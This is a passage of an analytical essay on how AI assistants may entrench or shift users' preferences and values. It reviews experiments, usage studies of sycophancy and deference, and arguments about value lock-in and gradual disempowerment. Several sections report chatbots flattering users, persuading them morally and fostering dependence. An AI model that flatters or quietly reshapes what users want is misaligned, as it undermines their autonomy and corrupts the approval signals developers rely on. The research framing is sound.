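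Burtch concludes that choices people leave to the AI converge, while those they make themselves remain diverse. This fits the model of accepted defaults, since few programmers would spend time explaining which seed they prefer. The finding also weakens any argument that infers similar beliefs from similar wording alone. But contests reward people for finding a different method, and most uses of a chatbot do not. Contests with more signs of AI use also had slightly more similar methods on one of two measures. Someone who asks for a summary of a political dispute may specify its length but leave the AI to decide which considerations matter, which makes the moral emphasis a default, like the seed.

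### Whether personalization prevents convergence

Personalization can slow the spiral of accepted defaults, because users don't have to explain tastes the assistant has already learned. Castro and colleagues prove that diversity can recover completely if the effort of explaining falls fast enough. If it falls too slowly and there is a limit to how unusual tastes can be, outputs may become identical before diversity can recover. By then the AI treats all users as wanting the same thing, and asking for something else doesn't change its output.

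In Thejaswi and colleagues' model of writing styles, personalization can preserve diversity indefinitely. Each writer has a personal model that learns partly from her own text and partly from everyone's. If the personal models learn only from everyone's text, they all receive the same updates, so giving each writer a separate model does not guarantee diversity. Real assistants often share an underlying model too, so they may store different information about their users and still have the same defaults.

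Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization does not prevent lock-in and merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their threshold for lock-in suggests that this understates the benefit. With one person and one AI, the condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself. At trust levels of 0.08 and 0.12, the product is 0.0096, about a hundredth of the corresponding value for 100 people. A personal assistant would probably trust its only user far more than a shared model trusts each of millions, and the user might trust it more in return, but the product would have to rise about a hundredfold to exceed 1.

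If they did cross the threshold, she would be worse off than a member of the large group. At a product of 1.2, her belief would rest on the equivalent of 22 observations instead of 2,200, and her typical error about the medicine would be 2 percentage points instead of 0.2. But different people would make different mistakes, which they could discover by talking to one another.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a separate AI for each subject as an alternative that keeps some of the benefits of sharing. Each AI learns from people who know its subject first-hand, and those people rely on it more than others do. In their model, this is always better than having no AI, and replacing the specialized AIs with a single general one makes people less accurate on at least one subject. A specialized AI pools knowledge from many people without tying each person to her own past, as a personal assistant can,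 so it avoids one source of the double stagnation described earlier. But this approach depends on knowing who is well informed, which is harder to establish for moral questions than for questions about headaches.

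## What experiments show about AI's effect on people's values

The models discussed so far assume that using an AI system can change what a person believes or wants. Experiments show that it can, but most of them measure smaller changes than a change of values, such as a new belief about a fact, a different judgement about one case, or a shift in the priority a person gives to a value while making a decision. Lasting values guide a person across many situations and usually change only over years. A half-hour experiment can detect the smaller changes but cannot show that lasting values have changed.

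### Value priorities during a decision

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas from Reddit. One stranger had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner likes to live. In each of three rounds, participants read a new dilemma, wrote their advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

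Participants first encountered AI in the second round. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The chatbots were instructed to help people reason without ever recommending a decision or arguing for a value. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations.

The main score was the weight people gave to personal values, such as success and independence, minus the weight they gave to social values, such as tradition and care for others. It shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more among people who had the conversations than among the readers, on a 1-to-6 rating scale. This is a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The shift came mainly from higher ratings for personal success, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell.

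In the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the differences between the people who had chatted and the readers were close to zero. About a third of this narrowing occurred because the readers had also drifted towards personal values. The people who had chatted therefore hadn't fully returned to their starting point, but the study provides no evidence that the conversation caused the remaining shift.

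The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent on the dilemma could explain part of the original shift. People's opinions of their chatbot did not predict how much they shifted, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest link. This matters because the model by Tomašev and colleagues assumes that an assistant shapes its users more as they trust it more.

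### Moral judgements two weeks later

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested much stronger pressure. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, and another to reason as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall results. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the two versions, in about 49 exchanges per person, and judged them again. Two weeks later they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

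In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act does enough good to outweigh the harm, and in the other ten it does not. Both outlooks reject harm that isn't outweighed, so they disagree only about harm that is. The researchers used this to give each person two separate scores:

utilitarian score = share of non-outweighed harms rejected − share of outweighed harms rejected

deontological score = share of outweighed harms rejected ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

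Someone who rejects nine of the ten non-outweighed harms and four of the ten outweighed ones has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a deontological score of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The table shows how each version moved the score it was meant to raise, on a scale where 0 is the average across the whole study.

| Version of the AI | Before | Just after discussion | Two weeks later | Share of the gain that remained |
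|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 72% |
| Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 81% |

The immediate gains are close to one standard deviation, about twice the effect Rahman and colleagues found. The experiment had no group without AI, but practice alone would not have made the two groups change in different directions.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time. Someone who only remembered her conclusion about each case would get the same score as someone whose moral outlook had changed, so the evidence doesn't quite show internalization.

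A second experiment, with 274 Americans and a control group that had no AI, tested whether the influence spread to new questions. After the dilemmas, people rated 11 proposed laws that the AI had never mentioned. The researchers estimated that the rise in deontological scores lowered people's willingness to vote for each law by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The proposals included abortion rights, the death penalty, compulsory vaccination and a ban on most gun ownership, so people had apparently become warier of new laws in general rather than more left-wing or right-wing. The estimate relies partly on a correlation between moral scores and policy views, and randomly assigning people to a chatbot doesn't show that the scores caused the views. The utilitarian version of the AI had no such effect on any of the laws.

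People rated these laws straight after the discussions. The study therefore tested whether the influence lasted on old questions and whether it spread to new ones, but not whether its effect on answers to new questions lasted two weeks.

This leaves two explanations for why the effect lasted for weeks in Lyu and colleagues' study but faded within minutes in Rahman and colleagues'. Lyu and colleagues used chatbots that argued for a position, and they also retested people on familiar cases. Rahman and colleagues did neither. An experiment by Teng and others, which Rahman and colleagues describe, suggests that the arguing matters. Five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. The persuasive chats were no longer than those in Rahman and colleagues' study, so length can't explain why their effect lasted.

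Rahman and colleagues also report earlier findings that when people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate, their stated attitudes later leaned the same way. Most didn't notice, and warning them did not help. An assistant that summarizes the news or drafts letters can favour a side even without instructions to persuade anyone, and its users rely on it far more often than these participants used theirs.

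### Learning a bias from an AI that learned it from people

In the experiments above, researchers gave the AI its instructions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments, with 1,401 participants in total, that included an AI that picked up its bias from people.

In the main experiment, 50 people glimpsed sets of 12 faces and judged whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

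Fifty new people then did the task. Working alone, they answered "more sad" 50% of the time. Over the next 300 trials, they saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. By the last 50 trials, 61% of their first answers were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for the same set, so they weren't copying it.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the faces don't reliably predict the answer, a model can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer, as in Taori and Hashimoto's nurse example. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the classifier on correct labels with a 3% tilt towards "sad", and it reproduced the 3% tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every set as sad.

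They also ran the chain with people in place of the classifier. The people in the middle passed on a bias of about 5 percentage points, compared with the classifier's 15, and the last group did not learn it. Participants were also less influenced by the classifier when they believed its answers came from another person. They then answered "more sad" in only 55% of the last trials.

The original bias was mostly a beginner's mistake. The first group answered "more sad" 57% of the time in their first 25 trials and 52% after that. The people who later used the classifier had also started with a slight bias and lost it through practice. The classifier therefore preserved and enlarged an error that people soon stop making, and brought it back in people who had already stopped. This resembles entrenchment, although it involves a habit of perception rather than a preference.

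Accurate systems improved people's judgments, just as biased ones worsened them. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a field of dots was moving right. An algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 percentage points raised their estimates by 2 points. An accurate one cut their average error from 15 points to 13.5. The two algorithms were equally influential by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

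The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns, the share went from 28% to 27%.

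These are changes in perception and belief, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long they last.

Large experiments on recommender systems have had mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The users saw different posts and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostile political content people saw on X over ten days, which moved their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points out of 100. So particular content can affect people even if switching off a whole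 algorithm makes no measurable difference, though neither experiment studied lasting values.

### Making an arbitrary prediction come true

An AI can also influence people just by appearing to know what they will do. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the player will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The money is already in place when she chooses, so taking both boxes always earns $1 more than taking Box B alone.

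In a study of 601 people, 42% to 45% gave up a guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they thought a random generator had filled the box. The AI had not predicted anything, because the researchers had fixed its answers in advance. In hypothetical versions of the problem, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI, so this kind of authority is not unique to AI.

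In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest it always predicted that they would take both. Its predictions were right 50.7% of the time in the first round and 59.2% in the last. Accuracy rose because the players adapted to the predictions, which never changed. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would have concluded that the AI was learning to predict the players better.

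This passes Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, since a different prediction led to different behaviour. But the rise in accuracy came from the group that the AI always predicted would take both boxes. For them, Box B was always empty, so taking it alone earned nothing and taking both earned $1. They could have learned to take both from the payoffs alone, without trusting the AI.

The other group gives better evidence of faith. Box B was always full for them, so taking both boxes earned $4 instead of $3, yet the share of people who left the dollar behind stayed about the same. Each time players left it, they found $3 in the box and a prediction that matched their choice, which may have looked like proof that the AI had foreseen it.

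The experiment provides little evidence about preferences. Players presumably wanted more money throughout, and they changed their minds only about how to get it. When asked to explain their choices, they rarely mentioned liking one option better.

### A month of conversations with a friendly AI

The strongest evidence that an AI system can change demand for itself comes from a longer trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted very eager for a personal relationship with the user, and assigned people to versions at random.

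At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points. But by the end of the month, people who had used a warm version expressed a 5.8-point stronger wish for future AI companionship. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised that wish by 7.5 points. Among 1,506 other people who had just one conversation, neither effect was statistically significant a month later.

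The researchers use a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when the conversations ended. By this measure, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Four weeks with a warm version of the AI had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

A company that trained on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people keep enjoying a warm chatbot. If it waited a month and asked what they wanted next, it would find more demand for companionship, partly because using the chatbot had increased it. Both sets of answers would favour the warm version, so waiting would not by itself remove the chatbot's influence on the answers.

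The trial has limits as evidence of a preference loop. It measured what people said they intended to do, and only until the month ended. Everyone talked to some version of the AI, so part of the difference may come from cold versions putting people off. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had no effect on how much people liked it and little effect on most other measures. This result doesn't support the idea that personalization strengthens an assistant's influence, although a month may be too short for what it remembers about someone to go out of date.

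Other long studies of AI companions deal with well-being and social life instead of values. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people, but it did not assign use at random and lost most of its original participants. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that two of the strongest earlier studies, one of them a year long, had no comparison group without AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included such a group in its test of the companion app Replika, but it ran for three weeks and asked about relationships and social health.

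### When users hand over value judgements

Records of real use cover far more people than any experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, partly for signs that people were handing their moral judgements over to Claude, for example by regularly asking it whether they were good people. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, in which someone systematically relied on Claude for such judgements.

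The researchers also looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or take over their decisions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with under 1% in software development. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so this is a fairly loose check.

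When people let an AI make a judgement for them, it doesn't necessarily mean their values have changed. People have long asked priests and parents what to do, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be harmless, so they also looked for signs of actual harm. They found people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and people who regretted sending messages it had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". They detected no case in which Claude had actually distorted somebody's value judgements.

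That is weak evidence that it never happens, because the search depended largely on people expressing regret or resentment. Someone who had fully adopted the AI's values would have nothing to regret and would report that all was well, like Alice, who ended up pleased with an assistant that supported her unhealthy eating. This makes partial or temporary influence easier to find than complete influence.

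In the same study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A developer who trained on those ratings could therefore reward the AI for encouraging people to defer to it. The researchers note that the higher ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, in which case the AI would be satisfying a preference it had not created. Risky conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people giving feedback may have changed.

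Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows where such influence would be most likely. In about 6% of a sample of conversations from March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a later test on difficult conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the model before it.

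*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that the experiments on sycophancy mentioned earlier also found that flattery about relationships can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its own records whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Without the second fact, there is no baseline for comparison.

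### Which steps of the loop the experiments cover

In a preference loop, an AI system learns a person's preference (step 1), acts on it (step 2) and changes the person (step 3). The system is then judged by the changed preference (step 4). The main experiments cover different parts of this loop.

| Experiment | What changed | Last measurement | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on dilemmas | Priorities during a decision | One dilemma later, in the same session | 2 and 3 |
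| Discussion of 20 moral dilemmas | Moral judgements | Two weeks after the discussion | 2 and 3 |
| Sad and happy faces | Perception | During the task | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Five rounds with two boxes | Choices | During the task | 2, 3 and part of 4 |
| A month of conversations | Wish for AI companionship | End of the month | 2 and 3 |

Even these entries overstate what the experiments show. In all but the face experiment, the researchers largely decided in advance how the AI would behave, so it was not acting on preferences it had learned from earlier users. The face classifier did learn from people, but from a different group than the one it influenced. In the box experiment, the researchers scored the AI on behaviour it had changed, but they never updated the AI.

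None of these experiments retrained a system on preferences that it had changed. Researchers could do this most easily with the faces experiment, by training a second classifier on the answers of the people who had learned from the first. Those answers leaned further towards "sad", and if they were also noisy, Glickman and Sharot's explanation predicts that the second classifier would lean further still. The researchers could check this against the true number of sad faces. The same experiment on values would have no true answer available, so they would need to compare the results with those of a similar group of people who had never used the system.

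## How entrenched preferences could affect the long-term future

A news digest that prolongs one reader's interest in technology is not a catastrophe. Several more steps separate a case like hers from lasting harm to a whole civilization, and there is less evidence for the later steps.

### From one user to a whole society

Take the woman whose assistant held her to an outdated view of privacy. Suppose most people in her country have similar assistants, and that cheap face recognition has given all of them good reason to care more about privacy than they used to. The argument for lasting harm then goes like this:

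1. Assistants stop people from caring more about privacy, or make them care less.
2. The effect lasts for years.
3. It happens to enough people to change what the country as a whole wants.
4. Developers train later models on those people's choices, and governments write laws and build surveillance systems to suit them.
5. By the time the harm is obvious, too few people want to change course, or those who do want to can't.

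The influence itself is the best-supported step, since the experiments on moral judgements and AI companionship showed it directly. How long it lasts is less certain, because the evidence covers weeks or months. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe an experiment by Gauthier and others with about 5,000 users of X. Switching on the platform's algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative and led them to follow right-wing accounts. The shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed, possibly because that feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so people would still have seen posts from any accounts they started following because of the algorithm. This might also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram.

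If AI systems push people towards new preferences, the pushes may cancel out across society unless most of them point the same way. Most are more likely to point the same way when many people rely on a few models. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses pay to build on. But if assistants hold each person to her own past preferences, they can slow change across a whole society without pushing everyone in the same direction, as in the double stagnation described earlier.

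Models can pass biases in text and labels on to their successors, but none of the experiments described so far retrained a system on preferences it had changed. For institutions, the best evidence is historical. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. An act of Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped the same gauge replace more than twenty others in the United States. Once tracks, trains and working habits fit one standard, changing it is very expensive, even if another would have been better. Jedlička expects early decisions about training data and rules to leave similar traces in later AI models. Chin and colleagues write that an organization may keep outdated goals because it has paid a great deal for an AI system that pursues them and can't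 easily be changed.

The last step, the claim of irreversibility, is the weakest. No experiment can show that people will never correct a mistake, and many values that once looked permanent have changed. The case for irreversibility rests mainly on arguments about technology that does not exist yet.

### How values could last indefinitely

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, responds to the common objection that the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade. MacAskill accepts that societies have always changed but thinks technology could remove the causes of this change. People die, and they can't determine the next generation's values or build institutions that reliably represent them after their deaths. Rivals, disasters and new inventions also upset their plans.

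MacAskill takes his definition of value lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. This definition includes values that persist against good reasons, but also values that include a procedure for revising themselves.

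Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental work, could make institutions permanent. MacAskill illustrates this with a government or alliance that dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and make every military and police robot obey it. It could store copies of the AGI in many places in case of attack. As later versions learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. It could also consult the original whenever the constitution needed interpreting, whereas courts today have to interpret founding documents whose authors are long dead.

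Other technologies could have similar effects. Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. People could choose the values of new AI systems, and perhaps of their own children, and could make their own religious or political beliefs unshakeable. Disruptions would also become less common. Inventions would become rarer as people discovered most of what can be discovered, and better forecasting would prevent many disasters and political mistakes.

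Values could become entrenched in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the means to make values permanent.

These arguments show how values could persist, but only if someone can build an AGI that keeps the same goals for an extremely long time. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in one of the weakest points in the blog's series on why this century could be the most important ever, and describes the series' treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

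Most of MacAskill's mechanisms also require someone who wants to lock in society's values, which a preference loop does not provide. But a loop could influence which values people hold when someone locks them in. Suppose the woman's country adopts an AI-enforced constitution while assistants are keeping public concern about privacy low. The drafters could consult everyone honestly and still give privacy little protection.

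*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes the related argument that people can never list everything they value, so any fixed list will leave out things that later generations consider important. For example, a governing system from 2026 might neglect the interests of conscious digital beings, and the system might be too entrenched to change by 2050, when people had recognized the mistake. The example assumes this entrenchment without showing how it would happen, but it does explain why even a perfect copy of today's values could do harm.

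### Losing control while getting what you want

Kulveit and co-authors (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", a process in which people could lose their influence without a dictator or a rebellious AI. In their scenario, businesses replace workers with AI that does the job better, so people matter less to the economy. AI-generated material floods the culture. Governments come to rely on efficient AI administration that gives citizens little say in decisions. Eventually, institutions stop serving human interests, and the change is effectively irreversible.

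Culture connects this scenario to the preference loop because it partly determines what people want. Even a business that responds perfectly to demand depends on those wants. If AI systems produce or select most of what people read and watch, they can influence the demand that other AI systems then satisfy.

An AI system that always obeys its users could still help entrench preferences. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity's goals emerge as billions of people argue with, persuade and imitate one another, without any parliament or other institution choosing them. An assistant that picks stories for users at their request also affects which ideas spread. Every user may have good reason to delegate that choice, but none gives instructions about the combined effect on everyone, so even perfect obedience would not prevent it.

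Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An obedient assistant helps people achieve their goals but may weaken their ability to set or change those goals. For example, someone who wants a fair and peaceful society might watch extreme videos that a recommender suggests, quit his job and join an extremist group. He achieves his new goal, but they say he has lost control because that goal no longer serves his higher goal of a fair and peaceful society.

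This test works only if the higher goal stays the same. If the man also stops wanting a peaceful society, his goals are consistent again, and by this definition he is back in control. Chin and colleagues accept that a person can be in control, in their sense, and still have bad goals. But their definition also excludes goals that would be met anyway, since nobody controls the sunrise just by wanting it. By the same reasoning, a person who always gets what she wants is not in control if she has come to want whatever her assistant was going to give her.

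Gradual drift in preferences differs from deliberate lock-in by a small group. In MacAskill's example of lock-in, the rulers choose which values to fix and build a system to stop anyone from changing them, so opponents know whom to oppose. Nobody chooses the outcome of gradual drift, and people may remain legally free to reverse it. This should make drift easier to undo, but it is also harder to notice, and replacing the government might not end it.

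MacAskill's account includes cases where powerful people could change their values but never do. He also thinks future dictators might not need surveillance, because they could design citizens who would never rebel. If a preference loop had already made people content with the status quo, a dictator would need to change them less to prevent rebellion.

### Reasons to expect correction

The arrival of new generations is one of several forces that have changed entrenched values in the past and still exist. MacAskill himself calls death a natural brake on entrenchment, and suggests that moral progress may work the way Max Planck thought science does, with new ideas winning as older scientists die. The technologies that might remove this brake do not exist yet. A child's first assistant would also have no record of her past preferences to reinforce, although its default answers would come from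 a model trained largely on data from older people.

Competition between countries could also keep bad preferences from becoming entrenched. Jedlička criticizes Kulveit and co-authors for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has strict AI laws, China has binding rules on content, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. If one country's assistants weakened concern for privacy, people there could see how others lived and copy them. But competition helps only if better values can spread. MacAskill describes a possible future in which defending territory is much easier than attacking it, so a regime with bad values could survive indefinitely alongside better ones.

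Wars, epidemics and inventions can also force people to reconsider their values. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people eventually recover from any single shock. MacAskill argues that advanced technology would make such shocks rarer. That would leave fewer opportunities for correction, but also fewer of the changes that make old values harmful.

Users can leave, too, although someone in a trust trap sees no reason to. Jedlička argues that people also resist collectively, and that Kulveit and co-authors include feedback that worsens disempowerment but not feedback that would slow it. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Highly skilled workers may be better at organizing than earlier groups whose jobs machines replaced.

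This is a serious objection to any scenario in which a whole society loses its jobs and influence without a fight. It applies less to preference loops, because people tend to fight for things they know they are losing, and a loop can leave them satisfied. Jedlička also notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and expects AI to gain defenders, such as workers whose livelihoods depend on it, as well as opponents.

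Slow change also gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people can study a gradual problem as it develops and use powerful AI to help solve it, whereas an AI takeover may be too late to stop by the time it is apparent. It also argues that aligned AI could increase people's effective control, so refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake. OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, which shows that a company can correct a problem its product causes, but that model's behaviour had changed abruptly. A slow change in what people want could also change what they see as a problem, and they might then ask an AI only for help in getting more of what they now want.

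AI can also help people change their minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with AI reduced people's deeply held beliefs in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An assistant that regularly gave its user good arguments against her opinions might leave her less entrenched in them than she would have been without AI. However, the researchers designed those conversations to challenge people's beliefs, while companies often train chatbots on users' approval.

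With today's technology, these forces make it hard to see how a preference loop alone could keep a whole society's values the same forever. The argument for permanent lock-in depends on most of these forces weakening at about the same time. MacAskill takes this possibility seriously because he thinks AGI could bring longer lives, more concentrated power and fewer disruptions within a few decades of one another.

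### Why some stability is desirable

A society that could lose any value at any time would not be safe either. MacAskill notes that it might seem reckless to leave the future open to a fascist takeover. The liberal values in the American constitution have lasted in recognizable form for more than two centuries. MacAskill also thinks countries might welcome AI-enforced treaties if they prevented wars. Chin and colleagues suggest that the slowness of international institutions may be an advantage, because it leaves time to check whether new goals are good for people.

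But a fascist could use the same argument to lock out liberal democracy, as MacAskill points out. If everyone accepted it, each side would have a reason to fix its own values before the others could. Permanent enforcement could also preserve a society's mistakes. The original text of the American constitution protected slavery, which the country abolished by amendment in 1865. An AGI that enforced the original text for ever would have kept slavery along with the liberal values. A society can make a right very difficult to abolish and still keep a way to correct its mistakes.

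### When drift becomes a catastrophe

A change can be permanent without being catastrophic. A railway gauge, for example, can last for centuries without doing much harm. Losing control is not always a disaster either. Chin and colleagues observe that people miss trains and governments lose elections all the time. They distinguish failures that fade as the rest of the system adjusts from failures that keep growing.

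In the privacy example, a later generation could still correct the mistake if people who cared about privacy could protect their own and try to persuade others, if the government could switch off its surveillance systems and still function, and if children grew up hearing other views. But people would have suffered from the mistake in the meantime.

The drift would become a catastrophe if these ways out closed in every powerful country and the value at stake mattered enormously. For example, a mistake about which beings deserve moral concern could harm vast numbers of them for as long as it lasted. The ways out might close without any obvious turning point, because with lock-in escape velocity, each extension of power could look temporary while making the next one easier.

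MacAskill considers it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely long-lasting effects, but this judgement covers everything from dictatorship to the settlement of space, so it is not an estimate of the danger from preference loops. Multiplying guessed probabilities for the five steps of the privacy example would also be unreliable, because the steps affect one another. If people relied more heavily on a few assistants, for instance, several steps would become more likely at once.

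Chin and colleagues use the ozone layer as an example of humanity correcting itself. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. The measurements did not depend on how people felt about the products that contained those chemicals. With a preference loop, people's satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure, but the loop itself can raise it.

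## Telling entrenchment from a legitimate change of mind

A system that never changed what anyone wanted would be useless as a tutor or a therapist. Breaking a preference loop therefore requires telling bad changes from good ones, which a person's scores can't do. In examples by Carroll and colleagues, an assistant turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and an AI trainer gets Diana to exercise, yet the scores are the same in both cases.

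One reply is that developers should add information the scores leave out, such as whether the material is true. Carroll and colleagues accept that missing information is part of the problem but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant. A social media feed influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and its designers would have to foresee what information matters for each.

The missing information must also cover changes that never happen, because entrenchment prevents legitimate changes of values. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones.

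### Asking her afterwards

The simplest check is whether the person is glad afterwards. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use a version of it for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. For example, a library café might list healthy food first because people tend to choose what they see first. *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, explains that Thaler and Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. She must be glad of the nudge, not just of her choice, since some people would rather make their own mistakes.

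This test works well enough for a salad but badly for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which change a person's core values. Becoming a parent is the usual example. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to change the mind of someone firmly against adopting a child. The person adopts, comes to love the child, and is glad of the government's methods when they learn about them. The nudge passes the test, although it seems incompatible with the person's autonomy. Sunstein himself, writing with Paul, has raised this problem.

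Expecting to be glad of a choice later can be a poor reason to make it, even when nobody is manipulating anyone. In Pettigrew's version of an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, the danger will be gone. She should clearly wait, even though if she went ahead now she would love her child, not wish she had had a different one, and be glad of her choice.

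People can also be satisfied because they have learned to expect little. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what a person can get. Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after an example, the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum has argued that women who have always been poor and powerless may accept their situation, so their acceptance doesn't show that it is fair. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship which finds that unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience.

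A news digest could produce a mild version of this if a reader stops wanting council news because she never gets any. But adapting can also be sensible, as when a singer who permanently loses her voice finds another ambition. So adaptive preferences don't always need to be reversed, and it matters whether the limit was unavoidable or the assistant created it.

### Asking her beforehand

A rule requiring people's approval in advance would stop Bob's assistant from ever showing him conspiracy theories. It would also stop Diana's trainer from nudging her when she is tired, because she doesn't want nudges then. And it would rule out any change whose value people can see only after it has happened.

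Pettigrew discusses a strict form of this idea, in which a person chooses the plan that best satisfies her present preferences and then follows it exactly. On this view, someone who chose a plan for her whole life could never rationally form new preferences and act on them. He asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control over her.

Past preferences may still deserve some weight. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and time*, criticizes the view that differences between people are supremely important while differences between the same person at different times are not. If he is right, it isn't obvious that someone's current preferences should simply override her past ones.

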